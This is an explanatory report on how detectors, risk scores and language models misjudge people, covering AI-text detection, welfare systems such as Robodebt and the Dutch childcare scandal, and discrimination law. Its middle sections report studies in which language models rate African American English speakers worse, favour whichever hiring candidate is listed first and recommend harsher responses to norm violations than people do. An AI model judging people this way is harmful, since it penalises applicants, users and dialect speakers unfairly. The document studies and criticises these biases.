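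In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors on average labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors got wrong had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

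Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors flagged far fewer of the revised essays, so a student could avoid being accused of using ChatGPT by using it. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports that AI detectors had a median false positive rate of 55.7 percent for non-native writers and 3.2 percent for native writers across six experiments. *AI for scientific integrity* notes that OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification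 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also relates anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writing for AI, and adds that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, can't produce a source for anyone to check.

Some detectors are unreliable even on longer texts. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, with a median length of 950 words. They had 135,389 manuscripts from an editing company, each in its original form and in a version edited by a native speaker. The figures below are false positive rates for seven of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

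| Detector | Original | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Each manuscript kept the same author and argument, so any change in the right-hand column comes from style. After the same edits, MAGE rated the manuscripts as less likely to be AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT rated them as more likely, so the two detectors can't both be measuring who wrote the text. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't measure a gap between groups. A detector that flags every manuscript also has a badly set threshold.

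The leading commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing much less often than they used to. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found error rates near zero for one of them, Pangram, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial products on 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8 percent), according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes fall mostly on non-native writers.

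The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts a university counts as flags. Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, but Epoch AI counted only an "AI" verdict as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both products on application essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and relaxed its confidence threshold. Applicants submit several essays, which adds to the risk. If the false positive rate is 0.5 percent per essay and errors are independent, an applicant who submits ten essays has almost a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag.

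Even a detector that never mistakes human prose for AI can be wrong about cheating. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of them. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent.

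All of those flags are correct if the question is whether AI was used for the wording. But many universities allow some help with wording, and students writing in a second language have the most reason to use it. The detector can't identify whose ideas and analysis are in the text. As with the oracle problem in the benefit forms, better detection makes the score a more accurate measure of AI involvement but not of misconduct.

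Karr and colleagues did not study student essays or multilingual writers, and they asked Gemini to do more than correct grammar, so the rates for light proofreading may well be lower. They also found large differences between subjects. Among unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2 percent in chemistry and 27 percent in theology. Nobody knows whether those authors used AI, so theologians may use it more, or their long, abstract words may look more like AI writing.

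### When a prompt sets the target

An institution can now skip the labels altogether and ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment breaks the rules or which applicant to interview. The prompt can name the target construct directly, which seems to remove the need for a proxy. But the score is then

P(the model answers "yes" | the prompt and the person's text),

and the model's answer depends on what it learned from its training text and from human feedback. There is still a stand-in, and it has become harder to inspect, because no column of recorded outcomes shows what it is.

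Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how such models respond to dialect by adapting an experiment from 1960s linguistics. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains, the original experiment played people recordings of the same passage in two accents and asked them about the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models a tweet in African American or Standard American English and had them complete a sentence of the form "A person who says this is ...". For each trait, they compared the probabilities:

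average of log [P(trait | African American version) / P(trait | Standard version)].

A positive value means that the model associates the trait more with African American English. The models were more likely to attach negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", to its speakers, even when both versions meant the same thing. Making the models larger or training them on human feedback did little to help.

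Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with 2,019 pairs of tweets and three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three rated the African American versions worse on average, even when they saw one tweet at a time. The gap was moderate for articulateness (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired rating differences) and negligible for determination.

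Showing the models both dialect versions of a tweet together usually widened the gaps, by 52 percent on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where a model may compare candidates directly. An audit that tests one text at a time can therefore understate the bias. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side gaps even wider for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. The researchers had expected the opposite based on earlier work, because developers train models not to say racist things about named groups.

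Crowdworkers wrote the test's Standard English versions, and if they tidied up the tweets as they translated, some of the difference in "incoherence" could reflect the tidying and not the dialect. Tidying is a less convincing explanation for the differences in intelligence or laziness. The pattern also isn't limited to English. Kondapally and colleagues describe a study by Bui and colleagues in which models attributed more negative traits to speakers of certain German dialects than to speakers of Standard German.

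The researchers also tried to remove the bias from LLaMA-3.1-8B by training it to give both versions the score it had given the Standard one. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others, and the improvement was less reliable when the model compared two tweets.

A prompt also determines whether the model should describe the world or make a decision. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, such as an upper-class White man and a working-class Black woman. They asked six models which person was likely to get the better outcome, and separately which person should get it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model treated both people equally.

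| Model | Moderation: likely | Moderation: should | Hiring: likely | Hiring: should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 100% | 3% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 99% | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27% | 99% | 10% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 60% | 94% | 8% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 97% | 89% | 65% |

The content moderation results are reassuring, since every model treated the two people equally at least 94 percent of the time when asked to decide. But the difference between the two columns shows that one sentence of the prompt can greatly change the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually predicted unequal treatment but almost never recommended it, so an institution that asked it who was "likely" to face removal, and acted on the answer, would be carrying out the discrimination it predicted. GPT-5.5 avoided this by predicting equal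 treatment nearly every time. Those predictions may be inaccurate, but the benchmark doesn't score accuracy.

The hiring columns need more care, because the "should" prompt told the model to select one candidate. An equal answer there meant refusing the instruction. The forced choices also had an unexpected pattern. In the main test the privileged candidate always came first, so Bhargava and colleagues ran it again with the order reversed. They scored a choice +1 if it went to the privileged candidate and −1 if it went to the other one. Among the hiring decisions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a choice, the average was +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the other candidate first. Half the sum of the two numbers gives the effect of who the candidates were, and half the difference gives the effect of their position:

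(0.68 − 0.91) / 2 ≈ −0.11 and (0.68 + 0.91) / 2 ≈ +0.80.

Sonnet slightly favoured the marginalised candidate and very strongly favoured whoever came first. An auditor who tried only one order would have reported a large bias in favour of privileged candidates. All six models preferred the first name in hiring, and all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate once Bhargava and colleagues averaged out the effect of order. An employer whose software lists applicants alphabetically could end up discriminating by surname.

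The wording effects are less stable than they may appear in the table. In a simplified version of the prompt, deleting the word "likely" cut the average difference between GPT-OSS 120B's two rates of equal treatment from 51 points to 6. Another language model wrote the scenarios, and they state each person's race, gender and class outright. Real posts and applications more often reveal these traits through names or dialect, so a model that does well on these scenarios can still fail a test like Kondapally and colleagues'.

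Some models also predict more punishment than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday violations of social norms and asked 871 Americans how family and close friends, acquaintances, or strangers would react and should react. They put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude-4.5-Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-12B.

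People chose "do nothing" 22 percent of the time for family and close friends, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. The models predicted gossip and confrontation too often, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers, where people mostly expected restraint. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint.

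This finding concerns what should follow a violation, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues' concerns whether there was one, although both point towards harshness. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro roughly matched the human ratings of how wrong the behaviour was, Claude-4.5-Opus was more lenient, and the three open models were harsher. A moderation system built on one of these models might recognise the same violations as its users and still recommend a heavier penalty.

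The human answers are also predictions, and Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish. If so, the models are even further from real behaviour than the comparison implies. The researchers tested only one prompt, and Bhargava and colleagues' experience with the word "likely" suggests that other wordings might change the result.

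## How a wrong score becomes a debt, an investigation or a lost benefit

A government that misjudges a benefit claim can take away someone's income or bill them for thousands of dollars, whereas a forum filter that misjudges a comment usually just removes a post. Because software applies the same rule to everyone, a faulty rule can harm hundreds of thousands of people at once. The severity of the harm depends mostly on what officials do with the result, including whether they check it before acting and who bears the burden of proof.

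### Why most flagged people can be honest

Suppose an agency uses a fairly accurate score to check 10,000 claims, of which 3 percent are fraudulent. The score flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

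The system is right about 90 percent of the claims, yet 80 percent of the people it flags are honest. In general,

P(fraud | flag) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and f is the false positive rate. Catching more fraud barely helps. Even if the score flagged every fraudulent claim, only 24 percent of the flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, with s still at 80 percent, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 2.5 percent.

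A flag raises the probability of fraud from 3 to 20 percent, which is a reasonable basis for opening a file but a very poor one for demanding money. If staff examine all 1,210 files properly, the errors lead to 970 unnecessary checks. If the agency instead sends 1,210 debt notices and waits for objections, and half of the honest people fail to clear themselves, 485 innocent people will pay, about twice the number of fraudsters flagged.

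### Robodebt: a year's income cut into fortnights

Robodebt is the popular name for the system that Australia's government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover overpaid social security. It used a simple formula and no machine learning, so the substitution is unusually easy to see. By law, many benefits depend on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The system therefore substituted an average for the target construct, actual fortnightly income. It divided the reported total evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time, as Justice Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* when approving the first settlement.

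Take someone who earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. They truthfully declare no income in any of those 13 fortnights. The formula gives

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight,

so they appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A person who earned $1,000 would be entitled to only $50. The system therefore finds an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, and a 10 percent penalty brings the bill to $6,435. The person owes nothing.

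The average is $1,000 too high in 13 fortnights and $1,000 too low in the other 13, so the errors cancel out over the full year. They don't cancel in the benefit calculation, because people claim when they are earning least. The average is exact for anyone on a steady wage, but wrong for people in casual, seasonal or intermittent work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an expert who reported to the royal commission on Robodebt, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

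Before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data for years without causing a disaster. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the commission's own overview, staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for exact payment details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. By late 2016, the number of letters it sent in a week matched the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

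The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the recipient had to disprove the figure. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Its website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, and some of the employers had since closed. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Anyone who didn't respond got an averaged debt by default. Some who did respond got one too, because they confirmed the yearly total without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

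The department could then deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds and send in debt collectors, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. The notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the amount. The law allowed the 10 percent penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income, but officials seem to have assumed that a debt based on averaged income proved this too.

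The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income. Officials defended averaging as a last resort, the best evidence available when someone had supplied nothing better. But a person may not answer because they have moved house, so a missing reply is not evidence of a steady wage. The commission accepts that some recipients had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many because the department never collected the evidence needed to identify them.

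### Why nobody stopped it for four years

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won on the ground that an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of those who won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so recipients could not easily find out that others had already won. The department responsible for social policy had received legal advice against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2018 it received a law firm's draft advice that reached the same conclusion, but it never had the draft finalised. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it was about to settle a test case in the Federal Court.

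Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and the 2021 settlement added $112 million. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a second judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to pay this compensation tax-free before the end of 2026.

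In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* later examined six people the royal commission had referred and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four. They referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

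The deception of the Ombudsman had effects beyond his own inquiry. His April 2017 report concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers then cited it against their critics. But he had assessed whether the software followed its rules, which it largely did, and the rules themselves were flawed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a clear route to a review. It also recommended that the benefits agency stop pursuing a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it to continue. These reforms would have helped many people whom Robodebt caught, though most of the measures still rely on the recipient to object. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney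 argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's by using software to accuse people of fraud. From late 2013 until 2015, its system, MiDAS, compared claimants' statements with employers' records. In some cases it averaged a quarter's earnings across its weeks, much as Robodebt later did with a year's earnings. When the figures disagreed, the system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

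The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest. A $1,000 discrepancy could turn into a $5,000 debt before interest, and the state collected such debts by taking wages and tax refunds. As in Sweden, discrepancies served as a proxy for intent, but here the penalty followed automatically.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that about 93 percent did not involve fraud. Staff had played some part in roughly 31,000 other findings, and the error rate there was still very high, at about 44 percent. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

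### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials and a harsh law did much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though many accounts blame an algorithm. The tax administration paid parents between a third and 96 percent of a capped hourly rate for childcare, depending on income. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on correct and incorrect past applications. Staff checked the applications with the highest risk scores by hand, but received no explanation of the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

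Nationality also mattered in decisions that didn't rely on the model's score. An anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and visited sixteen of its childminders in November 2013, but found no evidence of fraud. The following April the tax administration still classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, and almost all of them had dual citizenship. In many such cases officials used an "80–20" rule. They assumed, with no figures to support it, that 80 percent of the parents under suspicion were fraudsters and 20 percent were innocent. In the invented example at the start of this section, a fairly accurate score produced the opposite split, with 20 percent fraudsters and 80 percent innocent.

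Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and for years the authorities read the law as requiring them to repay the whole benefit if anything was missing. Suppose a year of care cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and a parent could show payments of only €900 towards the remaining €1,000. The parent had failed to document only €100 but had to return all €9,000. A missing signature could have the same effect.

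Parents in debt could normally repay what they could afford for two years and have the rest written off. Officials denied this arrangement to anyone they had marked as acting with "deliberate intent/gross negligence". A 2016 internal memorandum recommended applying that label automatically to every parent who owed more than €3,000, although it is unclear whether staff did so. As with Sweden's cutoff of two wrong days, the size of a discrepancy would have been treated as proof of a person's state of mind. The size of a debt was an especially bad proxy under Dutch rules, because an honest €100 mistake could easily produce a debt of €9,000.

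Appeals didn't help for most of this period because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full repayment until October 2019. It then reversed its position and ruled that the tax administration could consider whether a demand was proportionate. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Published totals of the victims vary because they count different things:

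| Number | Whom it counts |
| --- | --- |
| About 300 parents | Those whom an early compensation scheme covered |
| About 2,200 families | Estimated victims of the anti-fraud team's group investigations |
| About 8,000 parents | Those who fell foul of strict rules over small mistakes |
| About 26,000 parents | Those whom officials wrongly accused of fraud between 2005 and 2019 |
| Over 30,000 parents | Those whom the government later recognised as victims, out of more than 60,000 who applied |

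None of these figures is a count of people the risk model flagged. The model began eight years into the longest of these periods, so it cannot have caused all of the wrongful accusations. But it could direct more checks at people without Dutch nationality, and under these rules a check could ruin even a family that had made only a trivial mistake.

### Bank deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes its automated vetting in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The system checks applicants against government databases and looks for deposits in their bank accounts. It could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

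When deposits are counted as income, a person with no earnings who borrows R500 for food looks better off than one who goes hungry. The error probably affects some people more than others, because those who live on loans from relatives, or let a neighbour without a bank account use theirs, will have more deposits that aren't income. The harm here is a refusal instead of a debt, so the state has no money to recover and the applicant has to start the dispute. Applications and appeals were online only, which is a serious obstacle for people who can't afford mobile data.

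The number of recipients fell from 16 million initially to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. New regulations changed the grant in April 2022, so the fall doesn't measure wrongful refusals, but it is large enough to raise doubts about whether the checks were working. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for August 25, 2026.

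### Does it help that a person decides?

Agencies, including Sweden's, commonly defend a score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Robodebt's designers meant to remove that human, and Michigan's automatic findings had none. In the Netherlands, people did make the decisions, including some of the worst ones. Experiments can test whether staff correct a bad score or simply follow it, and the best ones come from child welfare.

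For a 2026 study, Wildeman and three co-authors transcribed caseworkers' discussions at 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams spent about 12 minutes on each. Teams with access to the score were supposed to reach a first view before looking at it.

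The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, one a 16 and the other a 20. Across the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate. Caseworkers found middling scores useless; one called a 12 "a very neutral number". Nobody questioned a score that matched their own judgement. If a score differed from it, they usually explained the score away, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or ignored the current allegation. They were right that the model did not use the allegation, but wrong to expect parents' criminal records to raise the score, because the model didn't use those either.

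These caseworkers clearly used their own judgement rather than rubber-stamping the tool, but accepting the scores they agreed with and dismissing the others taught them little about whether the scores were any good. Other offices may behave differently, because the tool was new, the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and all the meetings took place in one county. Having formed an opinion before they saw the score probably also helped the caseworkers resist it. A fraud investigator whose only reason for opening a file is the flag is less able to do so.

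Scores had more influence in a larger trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the study found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

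This is the best evidence that scores can help people make decisions, but later reports are as imperfect a proxy here as in Allegheny County. Some of the reduction could come from children moving to foster care, away from where the earlier callers saw them. The results also partly agree with the Colorado transcripts, because in both places staff largely ignored ordinary scores and sometimes acted on extreme ones. Staff therefore filter out many errors in the middle of the scale, but they are most likely to act on an error that pushes a family to the top.

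There is a good argument for giving staff some help, because their unaided judgement misses a great deal. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports another randomised trial, with 4,681 participants, notes that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Scores also don't always lead to more intervention. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 American counties and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent, with the reductions concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. Because officials decide which cases to confirm, the figure can't show whether fewer children were harmed or officials confirmed fewer cases.

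The most direct test of whether people notice a wrong score came from a technical fault in Allegheny County, which miscalculated some of the model's inputs so that screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong in this way. The screeners could see much of the same information about the family as the model, so they had a chance of noticing a score that didn't fit. An error in the target is harder to notice, because a model that correctly predicts foster care will produce scores that fit the file even if foster care is a biased measure of harm.

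In the same kind of hotline work, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation, even at the same score. Because child welfare offices lose staff quickly, an office that introduces a score to help experienced workers may, a few years later, be showing it mostly to people who have never done the job without it.

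## What the law forbids and requires

Few of the laws that govern risk scores mention what a score predicts. Discrimination law requires institutions to justify any difference in how groups fare. Data protection law gives people rights over automated decisions about them, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some kinds of scoring and sets conditions for others. A judge or regulator can still use these rules against a badly chosen target, but usually by relying on a general word such as "appropriate" or "necessary".

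### Discrimination in Europe

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin. Rotterdam's welfare model comes close to this because it used sex as an input and gave women higher risk scores than otherwise identical men.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. A biased target will usually count as indirect discrimination, since institutions rarely choose a target because of the group it harms.

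In the invented example of the incorrect forms, the model flagged 25 percent of the people who had learned the language as adults and 15 percent of native speakers. If most of the later learners belonged to ethnic minorities, one of them could claim that this gap was indirect discrimination. The agency would answer that it was trying to stop fraud, which is a legitimate aim. It would then have to explain how predicting mistakes serves that aim when 80 percent of the later learners it flagged were honest, and why it could not have sent them a letter first.

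The agency's best reply is that it has a more modest aim, which is only to pay people the right amount. A model that predicts mistakes suits that aim very well, and France's family benefits fund defends its score in roughly this way. But that aim would hardly justify a fraud investigation. A court applying the justification test can therefore catch a mismatch between what a score predicts and how officials use it, provided it holds the agency to one description of its aim throughout.

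Gaps in the law's coverage may matter as much as the legal test. EU directives forbid discrimination by race and sex in social security, but the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work. None of these directives protects people with low incomes as such, although the Swedish model selected people with low incomes about three times as often as people with above-median incomes. Human rights treaties and national laws sometimes go further.

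A claimant also needs figures. Once someone presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the institution. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that if women earned less on average and could not tell how their employer had set their wages, the employer had to prove that its pay system was fair. The same argument might work against a secret score, but the claimant would first need the group averages. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused for three years to release such data.

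### Discrimination in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which need not be intentional. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or passing marks on two general tests for its better jobs. This excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. The Court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

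Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court examined a target directly. An employer defended its tests by showing that the scores correlated with supervisors' rankings of the staff. The Court found this inadequate, partly because the supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could know what they were ranking. Psychologists would call this a criterion problem, and a model trained on managers' opinions has the same problem.

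To win a disparate impact case about hiring, an applicant has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. Under Title VII, the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well and that the employer refuses to adopt. A different target could be such an alternative. An applicant who could show, as the hospital study did, that a new target removes most of a disparity would have a strong argument. (Age cases are harder to win, because the employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

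Legal scholarship on algorithms has concentrated on feature proxies. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan proposes that if two algorithms predict equally well, the law should prefer the one whose inputs reveal less about protected traits. For example, a bank might predict loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which are both proxies for divorce. Under this rule, the bank should instead use records of military service if they predict default just as well and are unrelated to marital status.

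This is a sensible test for inputs, but it measures accuracy against whatever the institution has chosen to predict. If two models predict arrest equally well, only their inputs determine whether they pass. Fagan mostly takes lawful goals as given, but observes that a broader legal definition of an acceptable goal leaves more room for disparities. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares other researchers' definitions and expressly excludes the use of reconviction to stand for reoffending, because it raises fairness concerns but is not the kind of proxy the paper is about.

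### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the Federal Register (2025). In the order, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose this liability. He also asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use disparate impact, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

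That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unlawful. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the opinion would allow statistics on disparities only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the opinion is the executive branch's position and does not change Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

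People scored by public agencies have lost more legal protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many police forces and child welfare offices. Federal departments had extended this ban to disparate impact through their own rules. The Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025, and the Transportation Department repealed its own in June 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services removed its provisions on July 24, 2026, with immediate effect and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

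The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce rules of this kind, so enforcement depended on the departments that have now repealed them. A family that thinks a county's child welfare score is biased by race can still complain to the federal government, but under the new rules the complaint has to be about intentional discrimination, and a biased target can do harm without anyone intending it.

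The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the doctrine pushes institutions to balance outcomes by race, which the administration considers unconstitutional. This objection has some force against remedies that adjust scores or thresholds group by group, but it is much weaker against a change of target. A hospital can switch from predicting cost to predicting illness because it wants to know about illness, whatever the effect on the racial mix. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that the order misunderstands the law. It notes that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing settlements and injunctions.

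### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over automated hiring is a private one that Derek Mobley brought in February 2023 against Workday, which sells recruitment software. He had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use the software, and every one had turned him down. HR Dive reports that some rejections arrived almost at once or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automatic. Other applicants have joined him, and their claims now cover race, age, sex and disability.

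Workday doesn't employ the people who apply through its software, so the court had to decide whether applicants could sue it. It rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent if the employers had given it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

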